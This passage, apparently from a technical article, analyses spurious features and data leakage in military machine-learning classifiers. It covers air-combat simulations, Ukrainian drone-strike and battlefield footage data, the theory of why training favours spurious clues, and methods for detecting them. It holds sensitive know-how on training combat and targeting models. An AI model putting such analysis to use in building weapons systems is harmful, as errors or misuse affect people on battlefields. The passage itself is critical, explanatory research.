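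The usual remedy for a lopsided sample is to give extra weight to the cases it under-represents. That requires at least a few such cases, but the log contains no high-flying hostile aircraft. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include every factor behind the original decisions. They propose filling gaps with the experts' judgement where the experts decide consistently. This works only if those consistent decisions are correct. In the example, every crew left the high aircraft alone, so treating their restraint as a judgement that the aircraft were not hostile would add 100 wrong labels.

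### What exercises and simulators add

Real air combat is rare, so most researchers who study it must use exercises or simulations. MacAllister, Rupp and colleagues (2021), a team led by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, compared the two in *Using Machine Learning for Battle Management Analysis* before choosing simulation. Exercises have the advantage of real crews under strain, but the team warns that exercise data contain artefacts, and names "called kill shots and operational floors" as unrepresentative of a real fight. Called kill shots are kills that someone declares, because crews don't fire live missiles at each other in exercises. An operational floor is a minimum altitude that keeps crews from flying dangerously low.

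The team does not describe a classifier that learned such an artefact, but one might learn that a fleeing aircraft always stops descending at a certain height, or learn the referee's rule for awarding kills instead of the missile's actual performance. Exercises are also too expensive to cover many situations. The automatic systems may record where an aircraft was but not how its crew used the sensors, and people write down some of the rest by hand.

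A simulator records everything and can run thousands of varied battles cheaply, but its results are only as good as its models. MacAllister and colleagues note that pilots' tactics and teamwork are especially hard to model. They also simplified their own simulation by giving all the fighters on one side the same random mix of weapons in each run and ignoring the limits on what each type of aircraft can carry. Some simulated fighters may therefore have carried loads that no real one could.

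### Variables that follow from the outcome

An input can also predict the outcome because it is a consequence of that outcome, which is called *outcome leakage*. In one analysis, MacAllister and colleagues predicted whether the defending side had won from measures that included the loss exchange ratio. This ratio compares the enemies destroyed with the friendly aircraft lost, and its final value is not known until the fighting is over.

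Whether that matters depends on how the ratio is used. It is fair evidence for explaining a finished battle but useless for planning one. The team wanted measures that a commander could watch during the battle, a use that falls somewhere between these two. A commander can follow a running count of losses, but the model learned from the final count, which may be related to victory in a different way. Dantas and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data that described each engagement before it started.

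### The Lockheed Martin study

The Lockheed Martin study was meant to advise *battle managers*, the officers who direct a whole force, on what wins air battles. The team used AFSIM, a US Air Force simulator, to run 4,000 battles in which a blue force defended a target against a red force. Each run had random numbers of fourth-generation and newer fifth-generation fighters, random missile loads, and low or medium aggression on each side. The team then summarised every run in about 430 metrics.

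They trained a *random forest* to predict from these metrics whether blue had won. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees by majority vote, and each tree splits the data on whichever available input best separates wins from losses. It gives every input an *importance*, a score for how much the input contributed to the predictions. They treated inputs with high importance as candidates for advice. For the choice of forces, they ran the forest three times on inputs known before the battle.

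| Inputs | Accuracy | Importance of the number of blue fifth-generation fighters | Top input among those listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' forces | 0.843 | 0.073 | Red fifth-generation fighters (0.143) |
| Blue's forces only | 0.636 | 0.610 | Blue fifth-generation fighters (0.610) |
| Blue's forces, without the number of fifth-generation fighters | 0.670 | Removed | Short-range missiles on blue fourth-generation fighters (0.131) |

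Based on the first analysis, the team suggested that blue might need more sensors or better radar against red's stealthy fighters. After the third, they saw in plots of the missile loads that blue generally had more short-range missiles in the runs it won. They concluded that battle managers should load more of them, perhaps ahead of other missiles, but wanted further simulations to find out when extra missiles stop helping.

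Blue won 69 per cent of all runs, so a program that always answered "blue wins" would have an accuracy of about 0.69, higher than either forest that saw only blue's forces. When the team trained a separate forest on the runs in which blue used medium aggression, its accuracy was 0.556, although blue won 66 per cent of those runs. The team took the low accuracy as a sign that an important metric was missing, and a former pilot suggested sensor coverage. That may be right, but the importances from a forest that does worse than a constant guess are weak grounds for advice. The comparison with a constant guess would be unfair if the team had balanced wins and losses before training, but the paper does not mention doing so. It does not describe a held-out test set either.

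The importances were also unstable. All three analyses used the same 4,000 battles, yet the score for the number of blue's fifth-generation fighters rose from 0.073 to 0.610 when the team removed red's forces from the inputs. Part of this rise is expected, because importances are usually shares of a fixed total, and removing some inputs leaves more for the rest. But the fighters' share of the importance listed for blue's ten inputs also rose, from 32 per cent to 68 per cent, which redistribution alone does not explain.

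Correlated inputs make such rankings even harder to interpret. If a dataset contains the same column twice, the trees can use either copy, so each gets roughly half the credit. Deleting one copy roughly doubles the other's score, although the battles and the accuracy of the predictions do not change.

The Lockheed Martin data seem to contain this kind of duplicate. Since every blue fighter in a run carried the same weapons, the number of short-range missiles per fourth-generation fighter should equal the number per fifth-generation fighter. The two inputs do have almost identical importances, at 0.012 and 0.012 in the first analysis, 0.030 and 0.031 in the second, and 0.077 and 0.073 in the third. If the team had entered the number only once, its importance in the third analysis might have been about 0.150, which would have ranked first.

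A classifier can also recover a deleted input from other inputs correlated with it. Judging by their names, some of the inputs are the total number of missiles on all of blue's fighters of one type, which is the number of fighters multiplied by the missiles on each. A forest that no longer receives the number of fifth-generation fighters can still estimate it from those totals. Short-range missile totals may therefore rank high partly because a force with more missiles has more aircraft. Plots of the same totals could not separate the effect of the missiles from the effect of the number of aircraft. The team's advice still has some support, because short-range missiles *per fighter* scored about twice as high as medium-range missiles per fighter, and the number per fighter does not depend on the size of the force.

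The team could have checked this in the simulator by comparing runs with equal numbers of fighters and different missile loads. The comparison would be fair because they had assigned the loads at random. Real commanders choose weapons to suit the mission, so a log of real battles would rarely allow a fair comparison.

The study by MacAllister and colleagues shows how someone could mistake a spurious feature for insight. An input ranks high, a plot shows that the winners had more of it, and a pilot can easily think of a reason it would help. The researchers do not report a spurious feature, and their results do not prove there is one. They also point out that a forest ranks inputs without showing whether more or less of each would help, and they consulted experienced operators.

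*Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch* (2022) compared the predictive performance of several algorithms on simulated air combat. Random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, had the most consistent F1 scores when the researchers did not resample the data. A limited search found no study that compares algorithms on engagement data and also tests for spurious features. Secrecy may be one reason. For example, outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results of *PoKER* (2026), a model of how likely an air-to-air missile is to kill its target, because the data are classified.

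### Combat footage from Ukraine

In March 2026 Ukraine announced that its allies could train AI models on data from its war with Russia, Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, described millions of annotated frames (still images with labelled objects) from tens of thousands of combat flights. In August the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gave the number of frames as 5 million. The labels cover tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Most frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield information system.

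Frames from one flight can look almost alike, so the number of separate flights, places and dates matters more than the number of frames. If the March and August figures describe the same collection, each flight supplied between 50 and 500 frames on average.

Less is public about the labelling. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer technology group, told CEPA, an American think tank, that the data are carefully tagged and classified. Developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* found battlefield data in general very uneven, and one said that well-labelled, clean data were harder to get than raw footage. The ministry's announcements do not identify who labels the frames or explain how anyone checks the labels. (The half a million hours of footage in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) belong to a separate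 collection, which the American company Enabled Intelligence offers without naming its suppliers.)

DELTA also stores the results of attacks. According to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), troops logged more than 200,000 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026. Under the ePoints scheme, units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two videos. Analysts in Kyiv then classify the result as "hit" or "destroyed", according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that these verified strikes also help to train AI models, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). The announcements do not make clear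 how far the strike records overlap with the 5 million frames.

No public evidence shows that selective recording, artefacts or leakage has affected a model trained on these data, but all three are possible. Selective recording is a smaller risk for a model that only detects objects, because an annotator can label a tank that nobody attacked. But a tank that nobody noticed gets no label, and training would treat it as background. The ministry says its detection system finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets, but does not explain how it counted the targets that nobody found.

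The risk is greater for a model that predicts which attacks will succeed. Such a model needs data on misses as well as hits, but the published strike totals cover only confirmed hits. DELTA may contain the misses, because it has recorded mission performance more broadly since early 2026. The points also influence which targets appear in the records. In the autumn of 2025, officials doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, and Fedorov told the BBC that soldiers' motivation changes when the point values do. A model trained on older records could rate targets by their old point values instead of by whether they are worth attacking.

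The reward scheme could create artefacts in combat records, even though combat has no safety floors or referees. One soldier complained to the BBC that units attack already disabled vehicles to collect more points. If this is common, the records contain many easy strikes on motionless vehicles, and a model trained on them could overestimate the chance of a successful strike on any stationary target.

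The videos could cause leakage. The attack drone's picture cuts out when the drone explodes, and a second drone may then film the wreck. A model trained on complete clips to predict whether an attack will succeed could use the smoke or wreckage, which don't exist yet when someone has to decide whether to attack. Developers could prevent this by ending every training clip before the impact. Foreign companies may find it harder to discover such patterns themselves because the platform lets them train models without direct access to the underlying databases.

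## Why training selects the spurious feature

A classifier can come to depend on the background for two reasons. In some datasets, using the background lowers the average training loss. In others, the object alone would bring the loss close to zero, but the classifier still depends on the background because of the path that training takes to a low loss. Which reason applies matters when choosing a learning algorithm, because a different algorithm may follow a different path but still minimises the same loss.

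### When the objective rewards the background

Suppose a set of training images contains equal numbers of tanks and trucks. The background agrees with the label in 95 per cent of the images. The vehicle's radar signature, the core feature, is noisy and agrees with the label in only 90 per cent. For each type of vehicle, the two kinds of error are independent, so a misleading signature is equally likely on either background.

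The best possible classifier weighs each clue by its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of how often the clue is right divided by how often it is wrong. The weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20 for the signature. The classifier adds the weights when both clues point to the same vehicle. When they disagree, it subtracts the smaller weight from the larger and follows the background, which has the larger weight.

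| Background | Signature | Share of training images | Log-odds for the correct label | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | +5.14 | 0.994 |
| Right | Wrong | 9.5% | +0.75 | 0.679 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.5% | −0.75 | 0.321 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | −5.14 | 0.006 |

When the background and the signature indicate different vehicles, the classifier always follows the background, so it makes the same decisions as the ground rule in the earlier example of gravel and grass. It is therefore 95 per cent accurate on data like the training data, 50 per cent accurate where the background is unrelated to the vehicle, and 0 per cent accurate on vehicles with the wrong background. A classifier that used only the signature would be 90 per cent accurate in all three cases. Moving a tank with a typical signature from gravel to grass lowers the classifier's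 probability of "tank" from 0.994 to 0.321.

Better optimisation of the same objective can't help. The best classifier follows the background and has an average logistic loss of 0.119, while a classifier that used only the signature could do no better than 0.325. A faster optimiser, longer training or more images from the same sites would all bring the model closer to that best classifier. Engineers have to change something else, such as the sensor or the weight that the loss gives to rare images. If a better sensor made the signature right 97 per cent of the time, the signature's log-odds would be 3.48, and the best classifier would follow the signature whenever it disagreed with the background.

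A spurious feature can do this without being the strongest single clue. Suppose the ground and the day of recording each agree with the label in 85 per cent of images, again independently. Each has log-odds of 1.73, less than the signature's 2.20, but together they reach 3.47 and outweigh it. Real clues usually overlap, which makes their joint weight smaller than the sum. But the sensor collections described earlier often paired each class with its own place and date, so a classifier may have several such clues.

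Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ordinary training will favour a strongly correlated spurious attribute if it is relatively easy to learn. The worked example doesn't need that condition, because its core feature is noisy and the best classifier therefore uses the background however hard it is to extract. Ease of learning matters much more when the core feature alone is enough to predict the label.

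### When the vehicle alone would be enough

The radar networks discussed earlier seem to belong to this second case, since ordinary training made them depend on the clutter, but Peng and colleagues could retrain them to rely on it far less.

To see how that can happen, write the label *y* as +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck, and let the classifier's score f(x) be positive when it favours "tank". The *margin* m = y·f(x) is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss is

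ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, one example changes the weights in the direction

−∂ℓ/∂w = y·x / (1 + e^m)

The fraction 1/(1 + e^m) scales the example's effect on the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. A neural network trained on this loss has the same fraction in its gradient. An example that the classifier already gets right with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing to further training, whichever feature the classifier used.

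Suppose the outline matches the vehicle in all 100 training images, the ground matches in 95, and both measurements are +1 or −1. At the start, every image pulls with a strength of 0.5, so the total pull is 50 on the outline's weight and 45 on the ground's (95 images pull one way and 5 the other). If training fits the ground first, until the ground alone contributes 2.94 to the score, the 95 ordinary images then pull with a strength of 0.05 each and the five exceptions with 0.95 each, for a total of 4.75 per group. The two groups cancel on the ground's weight but add up to 9.5 on the outline's weight, which is less than a fifth of the original pull. Half of that 9.5 comes from the five exceptions.

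In this small example, the network would still learn to rely on the outline eventually, because no other feature can explain the five exceptions. But a dataset may contain no exceptions, as in the tank story, and then training pushes the network less and less towards using the outline. A real image also has thousands of other details that a network could use to memorise five pictures.

### Predictive features and available features

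The example assumed that training fits the ground first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines what determines which feature a model fits first. It distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, the share of training examples in which it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

One way to make a feature more available is to amplify it. In a linear classifier, making a measurement ten times larger makes the gradient on its weight ten times larger, and each change in that weight then moves the score ten times as far, so the measurement's contribution to the score grows 100 times faster at first. Another way is to leave the feature as it is and apply a complicated transformation to the competing feature, which the network then has to undo.

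Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two correlated features. The core feature was right 90 per cent of the time, and they amplified the other by various amounts to make it more available. The best possible classifier would make some use of both, so they measured how much more each network relied on the amplified feature than that classifier would. This excess is what training adds beyond what the objective rewards. When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive.

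The same happened in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours predicted the label and the team varied the size of the shapes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape predicted the label less well. The ground usually covers more of a radar image than the vehicle does, which may be one reason networks use the clutter.

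Which feature a classifier relies on can depend entirely on which is easier to learn. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two pictures in each image, with a coat or dress below as the core feature and a perfectly correlated spurious feature above. When the upper picture was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, the trained ResNet-18 still classified 99 per cent of images correctly with the upper half blanked out. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to classify than clothing, accuracy with the upper half blanked out was 51 per cent, no better than guessing. Validation accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases.

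The team measured difficulty separately for each kind of picture by counting how many layers a network needed before its answer settled. The argument therefore isn't circular, since they did not label a feature "easy" merely because the network had used it. The measure is an imperfect predictor. In a third comparison, the spurious feature was easier than the core one, yet accuracy without it averaged 69 per cent and varied by about 20 points between runs.

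An available feature can also be very rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, then added it to test images and counted how often the probability of that class rose by more than a tenth. When the pattern was random noise across the whole image, one to three marked training images among 50,000 or more were enough to increase the count significantly. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect. Accuracy on unmarked test images barely changed. Learning a clue that appears in three images barely lowers the average loss, so the objective is a poor explanation for this result.

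Researchers have not agreed on a general measure of availability. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists competing definitions of a "simple" feature: one that needs few straight pieces in the decision boundary, varies slowly across inputs, can be learned by a small model, or has a short description, among others. Paren expects most of these definitions to agree outside specially constructed cases. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic data based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel's top eigenfunctions are the patterns of labels that the network fits fastest. The more closely the labels a feature would assign match these patterns, the more available the feature is.

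### Gradient starvation

As examples become well classified, they contribute less to the gradient, an effect that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named *gradient starvation*. In the case studied there, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some. The network learns the frequent feature first, which shrinks the gradient and leaves too little of it for the network to learn the rarer feature properly.

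In a simple demonstration, *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trains a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clusters of points on a plane. When the clusters overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When a small shift opens a narrow horizontal gap between the clusters, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, several standard regularisation methods, and switching the optimiser to Adam all failed to produce a curved boundary.

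The paper also defines starvation formally. Let s_i be the strength of feature *i* in the training data and z_j* the network's response to feature *j* at the end of training. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

The main theorem proves that strengthening the stronger of two slightly overlapping features weakens the trained network's response to the other. It assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem can't separate their effects.

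Starvation favours the feature that training fits fastest, so whether it does harm depends on the data. If that feature is the core one, starvation can help, because the network has less opportunity to learn minor patterns that hold only in the training set.

### The maximum-margin argument

Starvation concerns the order in which a network learns features, while other work examines where training ends up after a very long time.

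When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the logistic loss has no lowest point, because multiplying all the weights by a larger number always reduces it further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless settles on one particular classifier. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. The limit is the direction of the solution to

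minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*

Training converges to the *maximum-margin* classifier, which has the smallest weights of all classifiers that get every example right by at least 1. Convergence is very slow, so training may stop long before it is complete.

Keeping the weights small favours features with large values. Suppose the outline is recorded as ±1 and the ground as ±10. A margin of 1 from the outline needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to ‖w‖². The same margin from the ground needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. However, the ground predicts the wrong class for the exceptions, which would seem to rule it out.

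With only these two measurements, a maximum-margin classifier should easily ignore the spurious feature, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observe in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Let u be the outline's weight and v the ground's. The ordinary images require u + 10v ≥ 1 and the exceptions require u − 10v ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities shows that u must be at least 1, so any weight on the ground only increases the total that the classifier minimizes.

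Real inputs contain many measurements besides the stable and spurious features, and these can change which of the two training selects. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 measurements each. One measurement always matched the label. Another was ten times larger and matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the large measurement was wrong 90 per cent of the time. The classifier got every training example right but less than 40 per cent of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Its training loss was around one billionth, so stalled training does not explain the errors.

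The classifier had used the large measurement for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Memorising is easy when there are many noise measurements. Squaring an example's 298 noise values and adding them up gives about 298. Multiplying each value by the matching noise value from another example and adding the products typically gives only about 17, positive or negative. A small weight on the first example's noise pattern can therefore correct that example while barely changing the classifier's output on the others.

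If five of 100 such examples are exceptions, the large measurement pushes each exception to a margin of −1, and the noise weights have to add 2 to bring it to 1. This adds about 0.07 to ‖w‖². Allowing for the disturbance to other examples might raise the total to about 0.25, still far below the 1 that using the reliable measurement would add. New exceptions have new noise, so the memorised corrections don't help them. In the experiment, the classifier got about 90 per cent of the test examples right when the large measurement matched the label and about 30 per cent when it did not.

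Puli and colleagues proved more generally that the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly depends more on the spurious feature than on the perfect one if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, there are enough noise measurements relative to the number of exceptions, and the spurious measurement is large enough. This can happen even when there are more examples than weights, so a model does not have to be oversized to learn spurious features.

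Nagarajan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way, and called the effect a *geometric skew*. Fitting many varied examples through the core feature needs larger weights than fitting a few, so a classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority and other details only for the minority. They also identified a *statistical skew*, which affects training that stops early. In the example with 100 images, the ground's weight starts to grow because 95 images outnumber 5. Convergence is so slow that much of that weight can remain when training ends.

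These results seem to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models were relatively unbiased towards available features. But in their data the two classes overlapped, so no classifier could separate them perfectly and the loss had a minimum. At that minimum, the size of a measurement doesn't matter, because making it ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller leaves every score unchanged. Size does affect the maximum-margin solution, which depends on the size of the weights. The argument therefore applies most directly to models that fit their training data perfectly, as modern neural networks often do.

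### A theorem for a two-layer network

Most of these proofs concern linear classifiers, or networks that behave almost like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for a two-layer network that learns its own features. The network trains by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights using the gradient on a small random batch of examples.

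Each input in their data is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁·x₂

so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. This is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) function. Neither number is any use alone, and the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The rest are noise. A smaller λ means fewer exceptions and a stronger spurious correlation. The core feature is perfect, and a network with only four hidden units can represent it, so the objective never requires the third number.

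The network's score is

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j · max(0, w_j·x)

where *p* is the number of hidden units, w_j holds the input weights of unit *j*, and a_j is its output weight. Every batch consists of new examples. The network never sees an image twice, so memorised exceptions, which were essential to the maximum-margin argument, play no part here.

In the first phase the network's outputs are still close to zero. After a very short period in which each unit's output weight comes to share the sign of its weight on the third number, the weights grow roughly as follows, with η for the learning rate and θ for the initial size of the weights:

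change in spurious weight per step ≈ η(|w_sp| + θ)

change in signal weight per step ≲ η(|w_sig| + θ·(log d)^C / √d)

Here w_sig is the part of a unit's weights that helps to compute XOR, and *C* is a constant. Both weights grow exponentially. Ignoring the logarithm, the signal's extra term is smaller by a factor of about √d (100 for 10,000 inputs), so the spurious weight becomes much larger early on. By the end of this phase, the network's decision matches the third number on almost every example.

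Most of the training takes place in the second phase. The margin is now large and positive for ordinary examples and about equally large and negative for exceptions. The ordinary examples have almost stopped pulling on the weights, as in the gradient calculation above, and the exceptions are too few to make up for it. Growth of the signal weight falls off exponentially as the average margin γ rises. The spurious weight now follows

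change in spurious weight per step ≈ η·w_sp·(1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)))

It keeps growing, though more slowly, as long as γ is below ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 5 per cent exceptions, that limit is ln 19, or about 2.94, which is also where the pulls on the ground's weight cancelled in the example with 100 images.

The theorem states that, with probability approaching 1 as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions. This holds after about as many training steps as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR if the third number were pure noise. The spurious feature therefore prevents the network from learning XOR in the time it would otherwise take.

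The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share of exceptions has to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. It also restricts the learning rate, initial weights, number of units and batch size. The conditions contain unspecified constants, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how many exceptions would be enough for a radar image of a given size. The theorem also doesn't cover training beyond the stated number of steps.

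LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence for the case where the share of exceptions is fixed. In that case, the average margin can pass its limit, after which the spurious weight shrinks and the signal can grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the signal emerged from around the 500th step when λ was large enough. The network kept the spurious feature, with some units carrying the signal and others the third number. With λ at 0.1, the spurious feature dominated throughout the run they show.

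They also analysed a simplified model of a single unit. In it the signal catches up with the spurious feature after a time

τ* = ln(√γ* / s₀) / R, where γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ) and R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and s₀ is the initial size of the signal weight. With s₀ = 0.01, the formula gives the following values.

| Share of exceptions (λ) | Growth rate of the signal (R) | Time until the signal catches up (τ*) |
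|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.280 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

With fewer exceptions, the signal takes much longer to catch up, although in this model it always does. The formula ignores interactions between units and some of the signal's effect on the margins, so the trend in the table is more reliable than the individual numbers.

Real training differs from this setting in several ways. Engineers use deeper networks, often start from weights trained on other images, and pass over the same data many times. Radar and radio measurements are continuous, while the proof depends on inputs of +1 and −1. The theorem covers only SGD, and other optimisers could follow different paths. The theorem also allows only one spurious feature and one core feature, whereas a real recording may contain many of each.

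Paren's experiments in October 2026 included that last complication. Each input combined six features. Five agreed with the label 60 per cent of the time, and the sixth always did. Each feature was encoded in a string of bits, and reading it required identifying which half of the string mattered and whether that half contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings made a feature less available. With 8,000 training examples, both a plain network and a Transformer (the design behind most language models) fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they had difficulty using the reliable feature once its string reached ten bits.

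Starvation doesn't easily explain the exception. When the weak features were only two bits long, and therefore easiest to learn, both networks kept using the reliable feature until its string reached 14 bits. If easy features prevented networks from learning hard ones, the shortest weak features should have interfered the most. Paren attributes the failures to a lack of data. Longer weak features also add irrelevant bits to every input, which may make the examples easier to memorise, as the noise measurements did in Puli and colleagues' work.

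## How spurious features are detected

A network's training loss and test score can be the same whether it has learned to recognize the vehicle or the ground, so engineers have to look for spurious features in other ways. They can alter or regroup the data, examine the trained model, or watch how training proceeds.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss | Must the suspect be known? |
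|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the suspect part alone | Recordings with everything else removed | Accuracy compared with guessing | Whether a model trained on whole recordings uses the clue | Yes |
| Remove, swap or randomise the suspect | A trained model and edited test images | Change in the output | Any feature that nobody edited | Yes |
| Accuracy by group | Test examples with the suspect recorded | One accuracy per group | Groups with few or no examples | Yes |
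| Hold out whole sessions, sites or sensors | Recordings with dates, places and instruments | Accuracy under new conditions | Patterns common to every session | No |
| Heat maps | A trained model and single images | A score for each part of the image | Features with no clear location | Usually, in practice |
| Clusters of heat maps | A trained model and many images of a class | Groups of images for a person to inspect | Patterns that people cannot recognise | No |
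| Neuron spurious score | A trained model and outlines of the suspect | A score for each neuron | Reliance spread over mixed neurons | Yes |
| Prediction depth | A network's internal state at every layer | The layer at which each answer settles | Spurious features that are hard to learn | No |

### Tests on the data

Training a classifier on only the suspect part of the data takes few resources, and engineers can do it before they build the real classifier. The experiments in which classifiers identified MSTAR vehicles from background clutter, and gases from readings taken before their release, were both tests of this kind. A score well above guessing shows that the data contain the clue. The clue may still be present if the score is no better than guessing, because it may be in a slightly different part of the recording. In the gas data, subtracting the first reading hid the clue at the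 start of each trial but not five seconds later.

Changing the suspect feature in test images directly measures how much a model relies on it. Someone who knows the field generally has to choose what to change, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) insert the feature into images that lack it and that the model does not assign to the class the feature accompanied in training. Their *spurious score* is the share of these images that the model then moves to that class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every suspect feature they tried. The measure that Yang and colleagues used for rare patterns also counts increases in probability that don't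 change the model's decision, so it can detect weaker reliance.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports an insertion test on ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. A coloured calibration patch appears in 47 per cent of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. A trained ResNet18 recognised 57 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 37 per cent after one was inserted.

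Le and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. In the original training set, 95 per cent of each kind of bird has the matching background. They varied that share and tested ResNet18 on the same birds against both backgrounds.

| Training birds on the "wrong" background | Land birds on land | Land birds on water | Water birds on water | Water birds on land |
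|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

In the 50 per cent row, the background carries no information about the type of bird, and swapping it barely changes accuracy. The worst group still scores 15 points below the best, probably because the training set has far fewer water birds than land birds. Worst-group accuracy therefore reflects both how much the classifier relies on the background and how hard the group is to classify for other reasons. Comparing accuracy on the same birds against two backgrounds measures only the reliance. In the 5 per cent row, the swap lowers accuracy by 21 points for land birds and 45 points for water birds.

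Accuracy by group is still worth reporting, because it can be measured without editing the inputs if someone has recorded the suspected feature. On ISIC, five networks had average accuracies between 83 and 86 per cent, but their worst-group accuracies were between 12 and 42 per cent. The ISIC training data contain no malignant lesions with a patch, so Le and colleagues had to create that group themselves.

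Groups can also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Murali and colleagues trained a network to find pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible in the image. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. Both comparisons used the same healthy patients but different sick ones, and patients who already have drains may have a more obvious collapse. The gap is good evidence that the network relies on the drain, though it may rely on it less than the gap suggests.

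### Holding out whole sessions, sites and sensors

Engineers who don't suspect a particular feature can still split the data by how it was recorded. They tag every recording with its day, site and instrument, and keep all the recordings that share a tag on the same side of the split. With six sites, they train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat until each site has served as the test. They must also use only the five training sites to set any brightness correction and decide when to stop training, or information about the sixth will leak in. Even ten thousand images from one site are evidence about that site only, so the spread of the six scores matters as much as their average.

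Test data should differ from the training data in the condition that will change in use. A radio classifier that will be used with new receivers should be tested on receivers that were not in the training data. Testing it with the old receivers on a later day is not enough. For a gas sensor that will run for months, the test recordings should be made later than the training recordings.

Holding out whole sessions for testing requires every class to appear in at least two sessions. If engineers recorded each vehicle type at only one site, holding out a site also removes a vehicle type from training, and no split can fix that. The test also misses spurious features that accompany a class at every site. For example, if crews always park tanks on gravel, the held-out site will have tanks on gravel too, so the test won't detect a classifier that relies on the gravel.

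When accuracy falls, as in the chronological gas test, the classifier may have relied on the old conditions, the core feature may have changed, or the training set may have become too small. To tell these causes apart, engineers need a test in which only the spurious feature changes.

### What reliance costs in use

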